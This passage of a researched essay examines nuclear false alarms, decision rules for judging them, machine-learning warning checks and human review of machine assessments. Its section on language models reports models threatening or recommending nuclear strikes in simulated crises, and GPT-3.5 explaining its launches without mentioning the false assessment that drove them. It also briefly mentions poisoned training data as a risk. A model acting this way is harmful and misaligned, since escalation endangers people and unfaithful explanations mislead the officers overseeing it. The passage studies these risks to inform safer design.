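| January 1995 | False | Probably false: radar tracked a real object, but satellites apparently saw no mass launch |
| A real attack with five missiles | False, wrongly | Real, once a second kind of sensor detects it |

The threshold rule would have wrongly classified the 1979 alarm as real, since, as Wright puts it, there was "no mistaking the signatures of an all-out nuclear attack". In 1980, the result would have depended on when and where the rule was applied. At SAC on 3 June, it would have changed from false to real in 18 seconds, and on 6 June, it would have differed between command posts.

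The rule could require the count to stay above 100 for a full minute. That would have ruled out the alarm of 28 May 1980, which lasted six seconds, but not the one in 1979, when test data reached the live system for three minutes. The rule gives the right answer for 1983 only because sunlight happened to produce five reports rather than the hundreds Forden imagined.

The agreement rule does better. According to Forden, three of the four alarms ended because satellites showed no massive attack, although he inferred what they showed in 1995. The rule is hard to apply when a second sensor has not detected anything yet or could never have detected the missile.

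In 1983 the radars might not have detected a missile until the last seven to ten minutes of its roughly 35-minute flight. If officers had treated the lack of radar confirmation as proof of a false alarm, they would also have dismissed a real attack for at least the first 25 minutes. If they had ignored the lack of confirmation, they would have mistaken sunlight for an attack. An agreement rule therefore needs a third result, "not yet", and instructions for what to do in the meantime.

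The rule gives the right answer for 1995, but it is unreliable because a real Trident would also have produced a radar track and no satellite report, since the Russian satellites probably could not detect submarine launches. To avoid this mistake, the rule would have to specify which sensors should detect each type of missile from each launch area. It also matters that the rule requires a "second kind" of sensor. If it had required only a second sensor, and the radar at Pechora also tracked the rocket, two radar tracks of a harmless object would have satisfied it.

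Agreement between sensors shows that an object exists, but the object may not be part of an attack. A satellite and a radar can both detect a test launch, for example. Brown told Carter that there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were flying in harmless directions. A usable rule would also have to consider where the missile was going, which was the best evidence in 1995 and is missing from both of these rules.

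### Combining the rules

An officer could require both conditions or accept either. The illustrative figures used earlier with Bayes' rule show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 90 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms show at least 100 missiles. Suppose also that a second kind of sensor, once it has had time to see the missiles, reports them in 99.9 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

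| Treat the alarm as real if | Real attacks missed | False alarms accepted | When a large attack passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows 100 or more missiles | 10% | 5% | When the count reaches 100 |
| A second kind of sensor agrees | 0.1% | 1% | When the missiles come into view of that sensor |
| Both are true | 10.1% | 0.05% | At the later of those times |
| Either is true | 0.01% | About 6% | At the earlier of those times |

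Adding the size condition to the agreement condition reduces the share of false alarms accepted to a twentieth, but it makes missed attacks about a hundred times as common. Nearly all the additional missed attacks would be small, so the harm depends on what a small attack could destroy. Requiring both conditions makes more sense before a missile launch, which nobody can reverse, than before a precaution that does little harm if the alarm is false.

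Waiting for a second sensor could take up half of an ICBM's 30-minute flight to the United States. Satellites and PAVE PAWS radars could both detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes, but it might land within 15. Accepting either condition avoids the wait, but it also means immediately believing a display like the one in 1979. Officers can accept that risk for a precaution they can reverse. SAC's new instruction had this form, although it used NORAD's confidence instead of the example's missile count. It allowed SAC only to raise the readiness of its forces.

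The figures also depend on the satellite and radar reports being independent of each other. If both had come from the simulation in 1979, the alarm would have passed even the rule requiring both conditions.

The Soviet Union wrote a rule of this kind for its Perimeter system, which it built in case an attack killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political or military leadership. If the conditions held, a few officers in an underground bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missile force. This evidence comes very late, but a computer fault or a patch of sunlight is unlikely to produce it. Even so, Blair was uneasy when he learned of Perimeter, because it combined so much automation with so few people.

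### Who would choose the number

No single office could choose a threshold on technical grounds. Intelligence analysts would have to estimate how an enemy would attack, and NORAD would have to estimate how large its false alarms were likely to be. Someone would then have to make the political decision of how many real attacks the country was willing to miss to avoid acting on one false alarm. The answer would be different for starting bomber engines than for launching missiles.

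Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. A threshold blurs this division, because whoever sets it must know what response it will trigger.

In June 1980, military staff wrote the interim warning procedures. The operations director for the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a message clarifying them on 12 June, and his staff went through them with the other commands in a conference call the next day. That day, a week after SAC had started its aircraft engines for the second time, Brown wrote to Carter to explain why SAC started them on any warning. Staff officers could set a missile threshold in the same way, and a president might learn what it was only after an alarm.

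Any threshold would also go out of date. In 1960, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have only 100 ICBMs, the Soviet Union would have had to fire every one of them to reach a threshold of 100. Once missiles carried several warheads each, it could attempt a disarming strike with 70 SS-18s and still fall below the threshold. The number of targets also fell. The United States had about a thousand ICBMs in silos in 1968 and, according to Wright, 450 in 2015.

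A change of doctrine is harder for the other side to see than a change in missile numbers. In *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, Brzezinski writes that President Carter asked Brown about "procedures for the conduct of a limited nuclear war". Carter signed a new directive on the use of nuclear weapons on 25 July 1980, seven weeks after the second June alarm, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. A Soviet rule that assumed every American attack would be massive could have become unsafe even if the number of American missiles had not changed.

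### Secrecy and review

A government has good reason to keep a missile threshold secret, since an enemy who knew it was 100 could open with 99 missiles. A rule that requires sensors to agree is safer to disclose. The American requirement for two kinds of sensor has been public for decades, and an enemy who knows about it still has to deceive or disable the sensors. Keeping the error-detecting codes secret matters even less, because they are meant to catch accidents.

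Secrecy therefore protects the threshold rule most, but that rule also most needs outside criticism because it depends on a guess about what an enemy would do. The American record suggests that such criticism would be difficult. Brown wanted to be "brutally honest internally" about the 1980 faults but to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". In January 2025 the government declassified Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen's memo to Brown describing the conference call of 13 June, but it withheld the passage on what commands should do when they received a missile warning. Blair wrote a study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that dealt with launch on warning. The Pentagon classified it so highly that it had proved impossible to find, the National Security Archive reported in 2019.

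### What a checklist leaves out

Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could cover every scenario, but they wrote that one would be "very useful" in a real attack because officers would be under extreme pressure. They also asked whether officers had enough training to balance the checklist against their own judgement.

The General Accounting Office shared some of this doubt. It considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable but expected more radar errors like the one at Mount Hebo, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Forden observes that after each alarm officials fixed the specific problem that had caused it. The separate test site built after 1979 could not have prevented the chip failure seven months later. Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might cause the next false alarm.

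Podvig has suggested that a checklist should let operators say that they do not trust the system and cannot explain what it is doing. The procedures in June 1980 offered no such option, so the operators kept moving to the next step until the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference about data that nobody believed. Podvig thinks they gave too much weight to a display of random numbers when the sensors in front of them showed no attack.

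This option would help only if the checklist also included the next step. An officer who distrusts a display should stop using it and rely on the direct sensor feeds and the telephone. Dismissing the whole alarm would be dangerous because a real attack could arrive while the display was faulty, as Hart and Goldwater feared, and an enemy might even cause the fault.

The option to distrust the display is also of little use if another rule has already made the officer act on it. The permanent telephone link set up after 3 June, described in a fact sheet from the National Security Archive, already gave officers something close to what Podvig suggests. SAC's crews still started their engines on 6 June because the standing instruction had not changed.

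### The case for rules

A fixed rule makes the response depend less on who is on duty. The Pentagon handled almost the same evidence differently on 3 and 6 June 1980, and Petrov believed that another officer in his place would have confirmed the attack. These decisions turned out well, but a country can't count on every duty officer to judge a warning as Petrov did.

A rule can also save time. An officer who already knows which two displays to compare can compare them in seconds, while the command posts spent much of 3 June telephoning each other to find out where the numbers were coming from. If the rule also includes a condition for ending an alarm, nobody needs to convene a senior conference to end it.

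The strongest argument for a fixed rule is that people can review it before they need it, which they can't do with a duty officer's hunch. Reviewers can run the rule on recorded alarms, as in the table of the four cases, and find that a threshold of 100 accepts the 1979 simulation. They can also ask whether a sensor could have detected the missile, or whether two data paths share a computer.

If the rule is bad, however, every command post that follows it will make the same mistake at once, with no dissenting officer to question it. Reviewers can also properly test only how the rule handles false alarms, because they have dozens of recorded ones. To find out how often it would reject a real attack, they must invent the attacks, using the same assumptions about the enemy that went into the rule.

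## Training a model to make the check

People who write a fixed rule need invented attacks only to test it, but designers of a machine-learning model need them earlier, for training, because they don't write the rule themselves. They collect example warnings, label each one as a real attack or a false alarm, and have a computer adjust the model until its answers fit the labels.

### From examples to a probability

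A learned plausibility check could use the same evidence as a duty officer, such as the number of missiles, their launch points and tracks, and the political situation. It could also use details that officers had no time to assemble in past alarms, including which computers each message had passed through, where the sun stood relative to each satellite, and which pieces of debris were due overhead. It would output the probability that an attack was under way, ideally noting which evidence changed that figure most.

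The check would be one step in the warning process. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises an American instruction from 2011 that divides this process into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch from background such as aurora and solar glare, discrimination means separating threatening launches from harmless ones, and notification means sending the result to command centres. A learned check would help with the first two. The instruction, which may no longer be in force, allows officials to adjust the trade-off between performance in each role and mistaken reports, but it warns that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

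A learned model can combine many weak clues, which a threshold rule of 100 missiles can't. For example, a count of five might lower the probability of an attack when all the launches seem to come from one missile field at dusk near an equinox, but raise it when they come from submarines close to the coast. The model can learn these exceptions without anyone writing them in, but it is harder to inspect. Anyone can work out what the threshold rule does at 99 missiles, because it contains only one number. A learned model may contain millions, none of which stands for "too few missiles", so nobody can simply read the exceptions out of it.

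During training, the computer penalises the model for each wrong or hesitant answer. A common penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives a real attack a probability of 50 percent, the penalty is 0.7. If it gives 1 percent, the penalty is 4.6, so confident mistakes bring heavy penalties. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its examples.

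The designers choose those frequencies. Suppose half the training examples are attacks, and the model gives a new alarm a 99 percent chance of being real. Because the training set has even prior odds, the model's output amounts to odds of 99 to 1. With the illustrative prior odds used earlier for a calm period, 1 to 1,000, the corrected odds are 99 to 1,000, or about a 9 percent chance of an attack. In a crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 10, the same output means about a 91 percent chance. Someone still has to choose the prior odds, because no training data can supply them.

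### No recorded attack to learn from

Data on real launches are plentiful. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (2026) that American sensors had tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025, and that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in mass salvos during their twelve-day war. A model can learn from these records what a missile launch looks like, and even a large conventional attack. None of the records shows a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia, so examples of one have to come from a simulator.

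The people who build a simulator have to assume how many missiles an enemy would fire, at what and in what order. If they assume that every first strike involves hundreds of missiles, a model trained on the simulations will learn that five missiles mean a false alarm, much as Petrov's training had taught him. If they include small attacks, the model will learn whatever share of small attacks they chose. The estimate of how often real attacks are small, which greatly affected the result under Bayes' rule, is still a guess, and it is harder to find because it is spread across thousands of examples.

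The scenario that reached NORAD's displays in November 1979 would have closely matched training data from simulated attacks, because both were made to resemble a real attack. A model that read only NORAD's processed data would probably have reported an attack with great confidence. A model with direct feeds from the sensors might have done better, but only if its designers had included examples in which the computers reported an attack and working sensors detected nothing. They might not have thought to include such examples before 1979.

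Mixing simulated and recorded data creates another problem. If every attack in the training set is simulated and every false alarm is recorded, a model can get a perfect score by learning to tell simulations from recordings. The simulated tracks may be slightly too smooth, for example, or lack the gaps that real radars leave. Such a model would have confidently classified the 1979 false alarm as an attack, because that alarm came from simulated data, and it might dismiss a real attack because the data contained ordinary sensor noise. Engineers can reduce this problem by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings and by simulating false alarms with the same software. They would still depend on the simulator's designers for the size and pattern of the attacks.

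According to Hayes, commanders in regional conflicts accept more false reports to get faster warning, because short-range missiles arrive so soon, while warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be almost free of error. Officers may therefore have labeled most of the available launch data under the looser regional standard. Before using these data, designers would have to check what each report turned out to be.

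An enemy might also tamper with the training examples. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of American nuclear command systems, lists poisoned training data among the risks. If an enemy added false alarms that resembled its own planned attack, the model could learn to dismiss that attack.

### Conditions the records barely cover

A model is most reliable on cases that resemble its training examples, and two of the four alarms happened in conditions with few precedents. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the 1983 alarm to illustrate the danger that a model in a warning system might identify an attack when there is none. The Soviet satellites had been in formal service for only nine months, a period that included one earlier equinox. The reflection that caused the alarm also required high clouds over the right part of Montana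 at the right moment. A model trained on that network's records might have had no similar examples, and the closest matches in its training data could have been missile plumes.

In 1995, a model would have had plenty of examples of launches from the site but few of that type of rocket. The launch site suggested a research flight, while the rocket's height and falling stages resembled a Trident's. Nobody could have predicted which clue the model would weight more heavily. If it had relied more on the launch site, it would have been right for a poor reason, because it might also have dismissed a Trident fired from the sea nearby.

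Old records become less useful for training a model when the sensors change. Albon reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that by October 2026 the US Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, whose spinning telescopes had watched for launches since the 1970s. The Space Force is preparing to field a new network. The old satellites recorded each hot spot every ten seconds, so a sensor that watches continuously will produce different data from the same launch. A model for the new network would have the least suitable training data in its first months of service, the same stage at which the Soviet network failed.

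Attacks can change too. Whiting told the Senate that China was developing hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight, and a system that would send weapons partway around the Earth in orbit. These could approach from any direction and avoid early-warning radars. A model trained on missiles that follow predictable arcs over the Arctic might not recognise such an attack.

Designers can partly address this by having the model measure how much a new case differs from its training examples. It could then return "unfamiliar" instead of a probability, which would have been useful in 1983 and 1995. But a real nuclear attack would also differ from anything on record, so officers could not treat "unfamiliar" as a sign of a false alarm and would have to go back to checking the sensors and making telephone calls.

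### What a perfect score would prove

Even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model makes mistakes at a true rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves open, with 95 percent confidence, set that chance to one in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

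The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*.

| Perfect score on | Number of cases | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| The Threat Assessment Conferences that Hart and Goldwater listed | 4 | 53% |
| Possible-threat conferences, 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Possible-threat conferences, 1977 to 1983 | 999 | 0.3% |
| Missile launches tracked in 2025 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
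| A test large enough to show one error in a million | 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

An error rate of 2 percent would be far too high. It would have meant about five false reports of nuclear attack in the busiest year of that period, which had 255 possible-threat conferences. Showing an error rate of one in a million would take 3 million cases, or 500 years of launches at the 2025 pace.

These figures measure only how often the model calls a harmless event an attack. None of the recorded events was a nuclear attack, so they provide no evidence of how often the model would miss one. A program that always answered "no attack" would get every recorded case in the table right.

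The limit also affects how much weight the model's answer deserves. Suppose the model catches every real attack, and the 147 conferences show only that its false-alarm rate is below 2 percent. Officers could then rely on a likelihood ratio of only about 50. With that ratio, if the model reported an attack, the probability of a real one would be about 5 percent in a calm period with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and 83 percent in a crisis with prior odds of 1 to 10. The true probabilities might be much higher, but the test would not have shown that.

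Designers could simulate 3 million attacks in an afternoon. If the model missed none of them, its rate of missed attacks would be below one in a million for attacks drawn from that simulator. The test would not measure how often the model misses kinds of attack that the simulator doesn't include.

The calculation also assumes the cases are independent, and historical alarms often are not. The false counts of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same fault, so a model's getting both right is little more evidence than its getting one right. Cases used in training cannot count as tests either. Any designer today knows about the four famous alarms and would make sure the model handled them correctly, so its success on them would be poor evidence of how it would handle a new alarm.

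### What a model could do better

The best argument for a learned check is that it could compare far more evidence than a duty officer, and much faster. Officials took almost six minutes to judge the 1979 alarm spurious, and on 3 June 1980 the command posts spent much of a half hour looking for the source of their numbers. A program connected to every display and sensor could have found the contradictions in seconds.

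The formula that Barrett and colleagues used for unresolved alarms, e^(−*w*/*y*), gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With three minutes to decide (*w*) and an average of three minutes to resolve an alarm (*y*), 37 percent of alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out. Cutting the average to one minute would reduce that to 5 percent. But a model can save only the time people spend comparing evidence. In 1983, it could not have shortened the wait for radar, which cannot detect a missile until it comes over the horizon.

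A model could also state its uncertainty. In 1983 the Soviet system reported a strike with the "highest" confidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear risk. A display showing a low probability and the reasons for it would have supported Petrov's doubts instead of contradicting them. But it is hard to check that the probabilities are right. About ten of every hundred alarms rated at 10 percent should be real, and no warning system has a record of real attacks to compare with.

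Recognizing natural causes is a more promising use, because they are well documented and leave patterns engineers can study. Hays reports that the US military is already exploring AI to help distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Similar causes produced three earlier false alarms, with the moon responsible in 1960, a falling rocket body in October 1979 and probably sunlit clouds in 1983. Much of this work needs no learning, since an ordinary program can calculate where the moon will be. A learned model would help more with clouds, whose brightness depends on their height, shape and angle to the sun in ways that are hard to write as rules.

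Faster assessment would ideally give leaders more minutes to think, which Hamre and colleagues had said better sensors alone could not do. But leaders would gain no time if the command system also moved the decision earlier. Hays warns that automation could lead people to act before other sensors had corroborated the first report, leaving too little time for human deliberation.

### What the American military is doing

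Computers have processed missile-warning data since BMEWS, but current projects combine many kinds of data. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge radar data, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

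The project's inputs and outputs are close to those of a learned plausibility check, although it covers space and missile threats in general rather than nuclear warning specifically. Its alerts are meant for use with an analyst taking part in each decision, with a person supervising, or in an automated process. Contractors have to show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems at detecting events, identifying them and working out who caused them. For nuclear attacks, the accuracy comparison would again depend on simulations.

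Senior officers have described similar plans. Whiting said that Space Command would "aggressively operationalize" AI and machine learning to speed up its decisions. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. A missile defence system can tolerate more false alarms than a nuclear command, because firing an interceptor after a false alarm wastes an expensive missile but does not start a war.

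U.S. Strategic Command has a stricter policy for nuclear decisions. In a 2025 statement to the Senate that Hays quotes, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a plausibility check informs a decision without making it. Strategic Command also says in its mission statement that it will not deviate from human-in-the-loop decisions on nuclear employment.

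According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. He rates automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models as high risk, and using AI to monitor sensors and flag anomalies as low risk. By his ratings, a learned check would be low risk if it only flagged a disagreement between two displays, but closer to high risk if officers treated its probability estimate as the answer.

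Models could also affect nuclear warning even if nobody decided to use them for it. Hayes points out that regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so faults in one can spread to the other. If an agency installed a model at a shared station to speed up regional missile defence, the model's errors could reach the officers who assess possible nuclear attacks.

### Language models in simulated crises

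Most experiments that test language models on nuclear crises take the facts as given and ask the model what to do, so they do not test whether it can recognise a false alarm. In crises that Kenneth Payne simulated with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

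The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and the wording, and gave each prompt to eight models five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. All five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. The researchers shuffled the options on each run and used a setting that lets answers vary. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct.

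A model's answer can also change with details that should not matter, such as the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each advised a fictional country in the tenth round of a contest over a resource called "oranium". The history of the first nine rounds was the same each time, and only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. A warning check used by allies who speak different languages would need testing in each language.

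Consistency over time also matters, because a model in a warning system would reassess an alarm as new data arrived. If it answered every five seconds, it would give 72 answers in the six minutes that officials took to assess the alarm in 1979. If each answer had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 50 percent. In practice, the answers would share most of their evidence, so the model would more likely be right throughout or wrong for minutes at a time.

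The closest experiment to a false-alarm test comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, which used much older models. Tao gave people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Some also received risk assessments, supposedly from a specialised AI system, that were right in the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the system reported a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

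Without the assessment, neither model launched a strike in ten runs of the fifth crisis. With it, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. The assessment also swayed the human participants. Ten runs are so few that, by the same calculation as before, a model that never launches in them could still have a launch rate of up to 26 percent. Even so, the false assessment had a large effect, especially on GPT-3.5.

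The result is a reason to be wary of using one model to check another. If the second model reads the first one's conclusion, its agreement is not corroboration, because it may be repeating the error. Tao recommends training such systems differently, running them separately and keeping each one's output from the others.

The models' explanations were also unreliable. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI assessment and instead described the warning data as high-risk, although it never launched on the same data without the assessment. An officer who read that explanation would have rechecked the indicators for a danger that was not there.

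## People reviewing a machine's assessment

If a model only advises, an officer still has to decide whether to believe it. It may well be right that people must keep the decision, but the four false alarms support this conclusion less than they seem to. Many people argue for it on the grounds that people judged all four alarms correctly and a machine would have reported an attack.

### Who was right in the four cases

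People correctly concluded each time that no attack was under way, but they acted on false data first. NORAD launched fighters in 1979, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines twice in June 1980. Commanders could reverse both steps, so neither shows that they would have fired missiles, but human review did not prevent either response.

Machines supplied much of the evidence that cleared the alarms. In 1979, data from working satellites and radars contradicted the display. Brown told Carter that neither the sensors nor NORAD's main computer had indicated an attack in June 1980, so the error was confined to one machine. In 1995, a radar track showed where the rocket was going. Petrov, in 1983, relied most on his own knowledge, but even he asked specialists to check the satellite images.

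Whether a machine would have made a mistake depends on its design. A machine using a threshold of 100 missiles would have misjudged the 1979 alarm, but requiring sensors to agree would have prevented the mistake. The Soviet computer's false report of an attack in 1983 shows only that this particular program failed.

Chatham House makes a better case for human oversight. Programmers could write rules for a warning system that take the number of missiles into account, but they cannot foresee every situation or ensure that a system trained in one environment works in another. A person can distrust a report without knowing what is wrong with it, as Petrov did with an alarm that sunlight had probably caused.

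People can also distrust a correct report. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner 25 days before Petrov's alarm, after radar operators had confused it with an American surveillance plane. Chatham House reports that the fighter pilot described the airliner's flashing lights to his controllers and still received the order to fire.

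### What four good endings can prove

Investigators could study the mistakes behind both airliner shootdowns, but a mistaken nuclear launch might have left nobody to investigate it. Wright credits the safe outcomes so far to the remaining safeguards "and our luck". It is hard to tell from the historical record how much each contributed, because the nuclear false alarms available for study are the ones that ended well.

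A simple formula shows how much this selection effect matters. Let *f* be the chance that people wrongly confirm a false alarm, and *c* the chance that a wrong confirmation leads to a war that leaves no historians. If historians do survive, the chance that their record of *n* alarms contains only correct judgements is:

((1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *fc*))^*n*

Suppose people are wrong half the time, and there have been four alarms.

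| Chance that a wrong confirmation leads to such a war (*c*) | Chance that survivors see four correct judgements out of four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a war that left no one to study the record followed every time someone confirmed a false alarm as a real attack, any record we could study would look perfect, however badly people judged. The four successes are therefore good evidence of sound judgement only if other safeguards would probably have prevented a war after a mistake. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that such safeguards existed in 1983. If he is right, Petrov's success is better evidence that officers judge well, but it mattered less to the outcome.

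The formula doesn't count survival as evidence, because only survivors can make the calculation. Someone could reasonably object that survival is a reason to think mistakes are rare or seldom lead to war. Counting survival as evidence removes *c* from the calculation, but four successes are so few that the method used earlier for a model's perfect score still allows an error rate as high as 53 percent.

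A good outcome can also make a weak decision look sound. In November 1983 Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. According to Chatham House, he acted on instinct and did not follow the standard procedure of alerting his superiors. His advice worked out well, but he later learned how extensive the Soviet alert had been and wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known.

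### Brown's safeguards and two critics

Harold Brown made the official case for relying on people in the memo on the 1979 alarm that Odom forwarded. He praised a design that put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". The 1980 failures further weakened his confidence in the computers. He told Carter in a Department of Defense memo that the situation was "very serious" and that he had acted immediately to strengthen the human safeguards.

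On 13 June 1980 Brown suggested how officials should answer questions about the alarms. He wrote that the safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated", and that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. A month later he warned Carter to expect another false alert from an unrelated fault, and said that the country had to keep its confidence in "the human element". Brown could consistently expect more false alarms and rely on people to catch them, but a handful of successes could not justify saying "all" or "no chance".

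His assurance also covered only the American side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan disputed this optimism. He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that a complex system should be expected to produce because its parts interact in ways nobody planned for. In his view, defence officials blamed a chip or a tape, avoided harder questions about the design and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

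Some of the official correspondence fits his description. On 14 March 1980 NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition of the November alarm. Less than three months later, a different fault put false missiles on SAC's display. Brzezinski assured Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that staff at every command centre had "performed well" on 3 June and followed their directions. That was true of SAC's controller, but his directions required him to alert the bombers in response to the false display. Carter's adviser Stuart Eizenstat suggested a White House study of accidental nuclear war, partly because it might help politically. Odom (1980) noted in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* that the Defense Department had already done a large study.

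Sagan's criticism does not fit everything that happened. Congress and outside experts also investigated the alarms, NORAD launched no fighters in June, and SAC changed its instruction afterwards. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, but without triggering alert measures. As Sagan would expect, the organisations had not stopped the failures, but they seem to have learned to react less to them.

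Podvig uses the June 1980 false alarm to argue that keeping a person in the loop guarantees little. He asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the program reached its answer. He also thinks the assumptions behind a procedure matter more than the technology. Planners who assume an attack could come at any minute will write that assumption into the checklist, and it will influence the judgement of the officer who follows it.

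The June alarms support Podvig more on what officers did than on what they believed, because procedures kept the alert going after the officers had recognised the data as false. An AI assessment could be harder to reject than the stray digits were, because it would probably look the same at every post and could come with a plausible explanation.

### What an officer needs in order to disagree

An officer can correct a machine's assessment only with an independent reason to think it is wrong and the time and authority to act. Officers in 1980 and 1983 had some of these.

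| What the officer needs | SAC and Pentagon officers, June 1980 | Petrov, 1983 | An officer shown only a model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Direct feeds from satellites and coastal radars | Dim satellite images, viewed by specialists | None |
| Knowledge of how the system fails | Little on 3 June, more on 6 June | Unusually good | Whatever training provides |
| Time | A few minutes | Perhaps 8 to 15 minutes for all checks | Whatever is left after the model reports |
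| Permission | To judge the data false, but not to delay SAC's first alert | Doubtful | Depends on the written procedure |

Raw sensor data matter most, because they can show that the machine is wrong even when nobody knows why. An officer who sees only "attack, 94 percent" and a missile count can consider only whether the enemy would attack now and whether it would use that many missiles. The size of the attack is weak evidence in a crisis and would have been misleading in 1979.

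Petrov's knowledge of the system partly made up for his poor data. Chatham House notes that 12 Oko satellites had already failed by the time of the alarm. The Soviets gave software specialists like him occasional shifts. A command that used a learned model could do the same by putting the people who maintain the model on duty with the officers who use it.

Whether officers feel free to question a warning depends partly on habit and partly on what happens to those who do. Blair, who met Petrov, thought that Petrov had not been "conditioned to respond to warnings by checking boxes". Petrov got a reprimand, and he told the Moscow News in 2004 that if he had been decorated, someone else "would have had to take the rap", above all the designers of the warning system. If an organisation cannot reward a correct objection without embarrassing its own engineers, the next officer has a reason to keep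 quiet.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a common way to measure it. People first answer alone, then see the machine's advice, and researchers count how often wrong advice makes them abandon a correct answer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a similar design with a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, people then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

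People changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 19 percent among people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 percent among those with more familiarity, and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But about half the advice was right, so many of these changes were improvements, and the rates measure how readily people deferred rather than automation bias.

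In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the survey group 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group, adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task.

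The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, which is hard to believe. Since the AI was right in only about half the rounds, this would mean people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The study counted advice as followed only when someone changed an answer, so it probably counted people who already had the right answer and kept it as rejecting the AI.

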